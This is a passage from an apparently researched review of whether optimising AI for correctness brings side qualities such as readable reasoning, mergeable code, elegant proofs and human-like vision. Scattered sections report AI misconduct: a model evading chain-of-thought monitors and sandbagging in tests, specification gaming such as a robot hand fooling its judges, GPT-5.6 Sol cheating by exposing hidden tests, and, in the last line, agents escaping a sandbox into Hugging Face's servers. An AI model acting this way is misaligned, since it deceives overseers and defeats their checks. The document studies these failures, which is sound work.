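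Jose's results also make the transfer utility rankings harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two of the models that most often wrote nonsense, ranked third and fourth for how much they helped weaker models. The two studies used different problems, and Roytburg and colleagues kept only those that every model could solve, where nonsense is probably rarer. A chain that spells out every step but occasionally lapses into gibberish may also be more useful to a reader than a short, clear one that leaves out the difficult part.

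### GPT-6 Astra

Much of the evidence about the newest systems comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is more capable and did better on OpenAI's tests of conduct. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But its monitorability declined, meaning that a monitor reading its chain of thought is less likely to detect misconduct.

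Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and stresses that most of these results come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

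Skill and conduct improved between these two models, while one kind of legibility got worse. The improvement in conduct may be slightly overstated, because if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer flags. Monitorability also differs from readability, since a chain of thought in faultless English can leave out a fact that a monitor needs.

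ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concerns readability more directly, because it describes the shorthand that Astra invented for the test's puzzle games, which come without instructions. In one version of the test, the model can choose notes to carry forward. Astra filled these with its own compact notation for object positions, game rules and the order of its planned moves. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

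These notes aren't clearly illegible, since ARC Prize could explain its examples. Like chess notation, the shorthand looks like code to outsiders but suits a reader who knows the game, and only Astra needed to read it. The notes are separate from the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize couldn't see. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep that hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so outsiders know least about the reasoning behind its best results.

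The change from Sol to Astra also cannot be attributed to stronger optimisation alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly about the precedent, not necessarily about Astra's own reasoning. Still, if the new design contributed to the fall in monitorability, that contribution would come from an engineering decision, not from the reward for correct answers.

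### Seeing as primates do

Image recognition offers a much longer record, with hundreds of networks trained over more than a decade. Researchers did not train the early networks to resemble the vision of humans and other primates, but for a time the more accurate networks also resembled it more closely.

Researchers measure how well a network predicts brain activity by showing the same pictures to a monkey and to the network. They record neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. Then they test the formula on new pictures. In an early analysis, a network's accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.92 with its success at predicting these neurons, although the link was already weaker among the best networks of the time. Engineers who wanted only to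 label photographs seemed to be building better models of the brain as well.

The trend didn't last. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks and found that the more accurate ones were worse at predicting neurons' responses. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%. The recordings came from two monkeys that each saw only 14 pictures, but Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report a similar reversal on three benchmarks. On one, networks' resemblance to the neurons increased until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that accuracy, the best explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. A network from 2023 that outperformed people at labelling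 pictures matched the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.

The third benchmark used people instead of monkeys. Players of an online game marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object, and the researchers compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Here too, agreement increased and then fell. The most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks. These clues can raise a score on internet photographs, where cows tend to stand on grass, but people pay little attention to them when identifying a cow.

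Other studies find that gains in resemblance to the brain slow rather than reverse. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares 594 vision models and finds a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and resemblance to brain recordings, with resemblance rising more slowly at higher accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) finds that the match with neurons levels off as networks and datasets grow, while the match with primates' behaviour keeps improving.

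Researchers may disagree partly because they summarise the data differently. Linsley and colleagues track the best match at each level of accuracy on their neural benchmark, which can fall while the average over all models still rises. A correlation across hundreds of models also combines the early improvement with any later change. None of these studies supports the original hope that resemblance would keep growing at the same rate as accuracy.

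Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found a similar rise and fall in a different property. They used each network's internal activity to measure how alike two images are, then compared the results with human judgements. Among modern networks, the more accurate classifiers agreed less with people. The researchers then varied one thing at a time, including the depth of the network and the length of training. Agreement rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell. Some networks that had gone through the training images fewer than five times did as well as the best networks trained directly on human judgements. Because this experiment doesn't depend on comparing different developers' models, it is better evidence that further optimisation for accuracy can itself reduce agreement with human judgements.

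The curve looks like the one in the budget example, but the 2023 study suggests that these networks still had spare resources. Linsley and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards a network for relying on the parts of a picture that people had marked. The six networks they trained this way predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, and earlier work with the same method had found no loss of accuracy. At that level of accuracy, a network could therefore score well with or without human-like vision. Human-like vision returned once researchers put it into the objective, as calibrated confidence and consistent language had. Nobody has shown that this would also work in the most accurate networks without making them less accurate.

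### Predicting what people find beautiful

Networks trained only to recognise objects can also be used to predict how beautiful people find an image, which seems an even less likely by-product of their training. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested 72 such networks on a set of 900 photographs. For each photograph, a formula fitted to the other 899 predicted people's beauty rating from the network's internal activity. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.75 with the real ratings, about the same as the correlation between a typical person's ratings and everyone else's average. In a second set of 562 images, people agreed less with each other, with a correlation of 0.46. The networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the average rating, higher than any individual's.

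Conwell and colleagues also tested the same networks before training, with random weights. Every trained network did better than its untrained version, so the information about beauty came at least partly from training. Learning the names of objects wasn't essential, because networks trained on unlabelled images did equally well.

However, *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compares twelve collections of artworks and photographs and finds that the features of an object-recognition network predict the ratings much better in some than in others. All these results also concern average ratings, so they don't show that a network could predict what a particular person likes.

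The larger limit is that predicting taste differs from producing work that satisfies it. A formula can calculate beauty from information in the networks, but its standard of beauty comes from human ratings. An object-recognition network doesn't produce pictures, and its objective doesn't favour a lovely photograph of a dog over an ugly one if the network labels both correctly. Similarly, a language model might contain enough information to predict which of two proofs a mathematician would admire, but still write the clumsier one because its reward covers only correctness.

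Someone could use predicted beauty as a reward for a system that generates images. The prediction would then be a proxy for beauty, and optimisation would favour whatever images score highest, including strange ones unlike any that people have rated.

### What else differs between the models

Another study of beauty shows how to handle the main weakness of these comparisons. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues tested whether learning from captions as well as images helps a network predict beauty ratings. OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, explained between 80.5% and 87% of the variation in ratings that wasn't due to noise, while the best model trained on images alone explained 74.6%. The captions could explain the difference, but so equally could the data, because OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs that it hasn't released.

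*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) compares models that share the same designs and 15 million training images and differ only in their objective. Replacing the image-only objective with CLIP's caption objective made no significant difference, while adding the caption objective to the image-only one raised the explained variation by about seven percentage points. Captions seem to help, but only in combination with image-only training, which the first comparison could not have shown.

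Comparisons of reasoning models rarely have such controls. Models from one company share data, methods and house style, so two of them provide less evidence than two unrelated models would. In the transfer utility rankings, removing one pair reversed the sign of the correlation. Jose's results show the same problem. Among models trained in similar ways, the larger ones tended to write less legibly, but size explained little across all 14 models because the differences between developers were greater than the effect of size.

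Researchers can try to adjust for such differences statistically, but only for those they know about. Linsley and colleagues knew the design, size and broad training history of hundreds of vision networks. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped explain how well the less accurate networks matched the monkeys' neurons, but no factor the researchers examined did so for the more accurate networks. The cause of the remaining differences is still unknown.

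Developers of the leading language models seldom reveal how much RL they used, what they rewarded, or whether they trained the chain of thought to read well. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary may be clear even when the original isn't. A developer could resolve much of the uncertainty by testing saved copies of one model from before, during and after RL. The family, starting data and design would stay the same, so the tests would show how legibility changes as accuracy rises.

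## Expert judgement of code, proofs and chess

A computer can test a program, check every step of a formal proof, or determine who won a game of chess. There is no equally reliable automatic way to judge whether the program is well made, the proof illuminating or the game beautiful, so researchers mostly rely on experts, or on language models in their place.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result. In an open-source project, a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) also reads each proposed change before merging it into the project. Maintainers often turn down working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

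METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent never saw the tests, and it passed all of them in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). Researchers reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge.

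| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but the other problems were about as common whether or not an attempt passed. Only four attempts passed, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. METR estimated that a passing attempt needed another 26 minutes of work on average, roughly a third of the time a person had spent on a whole task. METR's own researchers reviewed the code. Both projects have very high standards, so the code might have been good enough elsewhere.

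In March 2026 METR reported a larger study, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

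After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and about 23% satisfied a maintainer, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. If the true acceptance rate for human work were 55% or 81%, both plausible with so few changes, the adjusted gap would still be large, at about 16 or 30 points respectively.

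Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't fix the problem, it broke something else, or the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's style. If a change passed the tests without fixing the problem, the tests were a bad measure of working code. Only the last reason concerns a side property, so not all of the gap is evidence about side properties.

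The best evidence suggesting that a test score does not determine code quality comes from three models with nearly the same score. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 issues. Yet METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models', and most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. Similarly, accuracy on ordinary photographs did not determine how D'Amour and colleagues' networks would handle pixelated ones.

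Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. Their acceptance of AI-written changes seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field on release.

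The newest model in either study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for models from late 2026.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has a stricter check than a set of tests. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. The statement might be that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the proof that the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, so their sum is 2(m + n). The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that these tools treat a statement as a type of object in a programming language and a proof as a program that produces an object of that type. Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid, which makes it very hard to cheat.

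Lean would accept an equally valid proof that took fifty unnecessary steps to reach 2(m + n). It doesn't check whether a proof is short, clear or useful for anything else. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what a reader thinks it means. Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. This convention is harmless for people who know about it, but anyone who read the statement as ordinary division would learn something false.

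Formal code can differ from the written proof it accompanies. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code verifies a different proof from the one mathematicians are struggling to read.

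Formal proofs can be well or badly written. In *Algorithm and Abstraction in Formal Mathematics* (2024), Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works with Lean, argues that good style differs between formal and ordinary proofs, particularly in the use of computation and abstraction, and that formal mathematics has its own aesthetic. A reward for proofs that Lean accepts would not distinguish good style from bad by either standard.

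### Five measures of a good proof

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, try to measure qualities of proofs that a correctness check misses. Their benchmark, ProofRank, scores five such qualities on 382 competition problems at high-school level.

The researchers measure conciseness by having a language model shorten each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, then dividing the original length by the new one. A 350-word proof that shrinks to 100 words scores 3.5, and a lower score means a more concise proof. To measure computational ease, a judge (the language model GPT-OSS-120B) reads two proofs of the same result and picks the one that depends less on brute calculation. To measure cognitive simplicity, it picks the one that is easier to follow. Diversity is high if a model's four attempts at a problem use different techniques. Adaptivity is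 how often a model succeeds with a technique the researchers ask for.

The researchers compare two models at a time, using only problems that both solved correctly, and convert the results into ratings. A model rated 400 points above another wins about 73% of their comparisons. The table shows seven of the 13 main models.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
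|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

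The three most accurate models have the top rating on every measure except diversity, but this pattern doesn't hold among the less accurate models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many problems as Qwen3.5, but its proofs were 3.5 times as long as necessary. Qwen3.5 was the least accurate of the 13 models but among the best at avoiding heavy calculation, apparently because it tries elegant approaches in geometry where other models use laborious algebra.

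Petrov and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and adaptivity, which is unsurprising because adaptivity requires a correct proof. Accuracy's correlations with the other four measures are between 0.2 and 0.4, and they conclude that these measures capture something different from correctness. With 13 models, correlations that small are indistinguishable from zero, so they neither show nor rule out that quality comes with accuracy.

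Asking for a particular style had clearer effects. Telling models to be as brief as possible raised conciseness by more than 1,000 points for the typical model and lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. A milder request produced over half of the conciseness gain with half the loss of accuracy. Asking for lighter calculation lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

Much of the drop in correctness when models were told to be brief may come from how they wrote up their proofs, rather than from brevity and correctness competing for the same resource as in the budget example. ProofRank counts a proof as correct only if it is complete, and these models often left out important steps or asserted them without proof, so a model that had worked out the full argument could still fail. The other requests reduced correctness only slightly for most models, which suggests that much of a model's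 style can change without affecting correctness. But every request lowered at least one model's score by more than 10 points.

Rewarding a judge's opinion of style could favour wrong proofs. When Petrov and colleagues repeated the comparison with wrong proofs included, the five most accurate models did worse on 18 of their 20 ratings. Wrong proofs were often simple and high-level, and the judge preferred them to correct proofs that dealt with the difficulties.

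The models also differed from people in their choice of methods. About 24% of their correct solutions used a technique that didn't appear in the human solutions the researchers had collected. In geometry, models often converted the figure to coordinates or complex numbers and calculated, which is valid but might not suit a student learning geometry. Petrov and colleagues stress that adaptivity is the only measure on which everyone should prefer the same direction, since an expert may want a short proof and a beginner a long one. They used language models for most of the judging, so ProofRank is at best a substitute for expert opinion.

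### Mathematicians on proofs that teach little

Many experts have now given their opinions, often angrily. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026) signed it and posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

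For centuries, solving a famous problem almost always required a new idea, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. The signatories fear that a system which optimises for solutions will break this link between solutions and new ideas, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law. David Bessis gives a reason to care in his book *Mathematica*, which treats mathematics as a way of training human intuition and written proofs as a means to that end. On this view, even a correct proof fails to serve its purpose if it changes nobody's intuition.

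The Navier–Stokes paper is an example of what worries the signatories. Its 166 pages contain little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Another signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares the difference to that between being dropped on the summit of Everest and climbing it.

Two complaints are mixed together here: that the proof explains too little, which is a side property of the system's work, and that nobody learned anything by searching for it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises Tao's list of what a slow human search produces: expertise, a map of the surrounding territory, new directions and a record of instructive dead ends. People would miss out on most of these even if an AI proof were very clear, so a better reward for OpenAI's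 model can't replace them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls that at about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and found out so much about sequences of differences that he later understood the subject far better than he otherwise would have.

Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its central claim. Some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means. For the second group, a solved problem is the goal itself rather than a proxy. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him.

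Others argue that certainty is worth having by itself. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. They build on the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A formally verified machine proof would in one respect be safer to build on. When Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, referees spent years on the proof and still couldn't certify all of it, so he looked for a way to have a computer check it.

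The other response, by M. Levent Doğan, makes an argument similar to Kerr's. Universities count papers and citations while claiming to value understanding, so Doğan finds it strange that mathematicians blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities reward.

A clear version of a proof can also come later. Tao suggests building libraries of rough machine proofs that people then refine. Human proofs often start rough too, and the declaration itself describes the long process of simplification that follows. But that process needs willing mathematicians. If machines produce proofs faster than people can rework them, it won't help much that any particular proof could be made clear. Tao called this danger "proof indigestion" in a July lecture, which Marcus describes in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*.

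### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced most of them using a fixed procedure and about three hours of heavy computing each.

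The results impressed some mathematicians. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would win a Fields Medal instantly. He was praising the achievement, and in any case people had edited that paper to make it more readable.

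Reactions to the writing were much worse. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer's who found a favourite problem among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that researchers quoted in the press also found explanations that made no sense. These are anecdotes about a handful of papers, and nobody has yet had experts rate a random sample of the 722 for clarity.

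Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Unclear writing makes such errors harder to find, particularly in the many papers without a Lean version. Legibility therefore matters even to someone who cares only about correctness, unless a formal check has already established whether the proof is correct.

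Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI says it will improve citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). If later papers read better, it will probably be because OpenAI worked on readability, so the improvement will provide little evidence on whether readability follows from solving harder problems.

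### Why AlphaZero's chess looked beautiful

Chess offers the most favourable case. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, starting with the rules and no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the method in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). For each position, a network estimates the result, v, and gives each move a probability, p. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, its result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then lowers

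(z − v)² − Σ π · ln p

along with a small penalty on large weights. Nothing in this formula refers to style. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

Strong chess players admired how AlphaZero won. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, studied its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). They describe attacks on the opponent's king, supported by advancing rook's pawns, and sacrifices that bring no immediate gain but leave the opponent's pieces cramped for the rest of the game. Sadler compared studying the games to discovering the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was pleased to see a dynamic style that he thought resembled his own.

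Training to win can plausibly explain this style. Older programs judged positions with a handwritten formula that gave each piece a value in pawns and adjusted for things like king safety. AlphaZero's v estimates the expected result directly. Suppose that giving up a knight leads to a win 60% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 10%, for an average of 0.5, while keeping the knight averages 0.1. AlphaZero will give up the knight, but a program that counts a knight as three pawns will keep it unless it searches far enough ahead to find the compensation.

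No program can search to the end of most games, so a strong player needs a good sense of which positions are promising. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao says that AlphaZero has in effect developed a "sense of smell" for chess positions. Such judgement raises the score, so training can produce it. People happen to find some of the resulting moves beautiful, especially a sacrifice whose purpose becomes clear only 20 moves later.

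The beauty of the play depends on the rules of the game as well as the objective. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik (2020) retrained the system on nine altered versions of chess. The objective was to win in every version, but some produced much livelier games than others. Kramnik, another former world champion, assessed the play. He particularly liked a version in which players may capture their own pieces, and considered it an improvement on ordinary chess. Under the normal rules, AlphaZero drew the great majority of its games against itself. The spectacular attacks that people remember came largely from games against Stockfish, which evaluated them incorrectly.

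### Beautiful but not human

AlphaZero's style isn't especially human, though it may be beautiful. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a set of networks similar in design to AlphaZero's but trained to predict the moves of amateurs at nine levels of skill. Maia predicted about half of the moves correctly. Stockfish and Leela (an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero) matched the human player's move less often, and making them weaker didn't make them play like weaker people. As in the driving experiments, a system trained on human examples picked up human habits that one trained to succeed did not.

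A low match with amateurs is no criticism of AlphaZero's style, since many of the moves it failed to match were mistakes. But it does show that play can be beautiful without resembling the way people play. Sadler and Regan admired AlphaZero partly because it found moves people would not have considered. For the same reason, it may be useless for a beginner to practise against, even if its games are wonderful to watch.

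People can learn some chess ideas from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it was rare in human games and a weaker network could learn it from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones, though by very different amounts.

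The experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. Even if all of it came from AlphaZero's ideas, the experiment tested only ideas that the weaker network could learn, because the researchers had discarded the rest. Training AlphaZero to win produced some knowledge that experts can learn, but finding that knowledge and presenting it in a form they could use took a separate research project.

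### How far to trust the experts

The panels in all these studies are very small. METR calculated its margins of error by resampling the code changes, so the margins don't account for variation between maintainers. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing changes. The four maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of code that other maintainers had merged, so a different four could have produced noticeably different results.

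Most of the experts also knew whose work they were judging. METR hid the author, but everyone who praised AlphaZero knew that a machine had taught itself to play that way, which is remarkable regardless of how the moves look. Sadler and Regan wrote with DeepMind's cooperation, Kramnik co-authored work with DeepMind's researchers, and Sadler had chosen 20 of the best games for the company to publish. The mathematicians reading OpenAI's manuscripts also knew who had produced them, and many were furious with the company at the time. A fairer test would mix machine games or proofs with human ones of similar strength and ask experts to rate them without seeing names.

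Success also changes what experts admire. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play, and advancing the rook's pawn soon became fashionable among grandmasters. If experts come to admire whatever wins, their admiration is weak evidence that winning play is beautiful by their earlier standards. Taste doesn't always follow success, though. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao recalls that Kepler found his theory fitting the planets' orbits around the five regular solids absolutely beautiful, but it was wrong.

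The larger problem is that we often can't tell whether what experts like or dislike comes from the objective. DeepMind published AlphaZero's objective, so we know that it contained no reward for style. The companies behind the coding models rarely reveal what they rewarded, so they may have trained for the style that experts like or dislike. OpenAI has not named the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts or disclosed the prompts it was given, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The prompts matter because asking for a clear explanation could produce a very different paper from asking only for a proof.

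## Records of specification gaming and the traits that spread from it

In specification gaming, a system gets its score without producing the intended result. This differs from a clumsy proof, which experts usually agree still proves the theorem.

### A catalogue of loopholes

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna merged several scattered lists of specification gaming examples into one and asked readers to submit any that were missing (*Specification gaming examples in AI*, 2018). The catalogue covers RL agents and evolutionary algorithms. It is for clear hacks, not solutions that are merely mediocre. By April 2020 it held about 60 examples (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020).

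OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

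The boat neither finished the race nor drove in an orderly way. Finishing was the purpose of the race, so the score was a bad measure of that purpose. Orderly driving is a side property, since a boat could ram its rivals and still win. A reward for finishing would have encouraged orderly driving only if crashes slowed the boat down.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets in the boat race as reward shaping, or giving small rewards along the way to make a goal easier to learn. Shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best if it is "potential-based", meaning that designers give each position a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and reward only changes in that number. A boat that goes from 300 metres to 350 and circles back would gain 50 and lose 50 (ignoring discounting), so it would get no net reward for the loop. When the boat is rewarded for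 hitting targets that reappear, it gains points on every lap.

In another entry, from a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, researchers wanted to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged the hand's attempts through a camera, and a reward model learned from their judgements rather than from a formula for grasping. This assumed that anything that looked like a grasp would be one. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it.

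The hand did not grasp the object, and the camera view did not reliably show what the hand was doing. The evaluators had relied on that view, but the reward covered only how the attempt looked. The provers that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to convince a verifier had a similar fault.

Closing one loophole can leave another open. In a Lego task, researchers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Other loopholes are in the simulator, not the reward. One simulated robot was meant to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

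### What the catalogue leaves out

Like other records of failures, the catalogue shows that failures happen but not how often, because it doesn't include the number of training runs. Sixty failures would be a rate of one in ten if they came from 600 runs, but one in ten thousand if they came from 600,000.

The catalogue leaves out systems that behaved as intended and hacks that nobody noticed, so it could make gaming look either more or less common than it is. OpenAI remarks that imperfect proxies often work well, and Krakovna and colleagues call gaming common, but neither gives a rate.

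The catalogue also includes only unwelcome results, although the same kind of search can produce welcome ones. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to raise a score, but people admire Move 37 because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to separate the welcome ones from the unwelcome ones.

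### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

A fixed set of tests can give a rate, because the testers know how many attempts there were. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. Some of its intermediate submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

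| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

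METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR doesn't state the rate in its summary, and it warns that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect it. We therefore can't infer from these tests how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see. It credits OpenAI with monitoring the model closely and not training against the chain of thought. Such training would have rewarded the model for hiding its intentions. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

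In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

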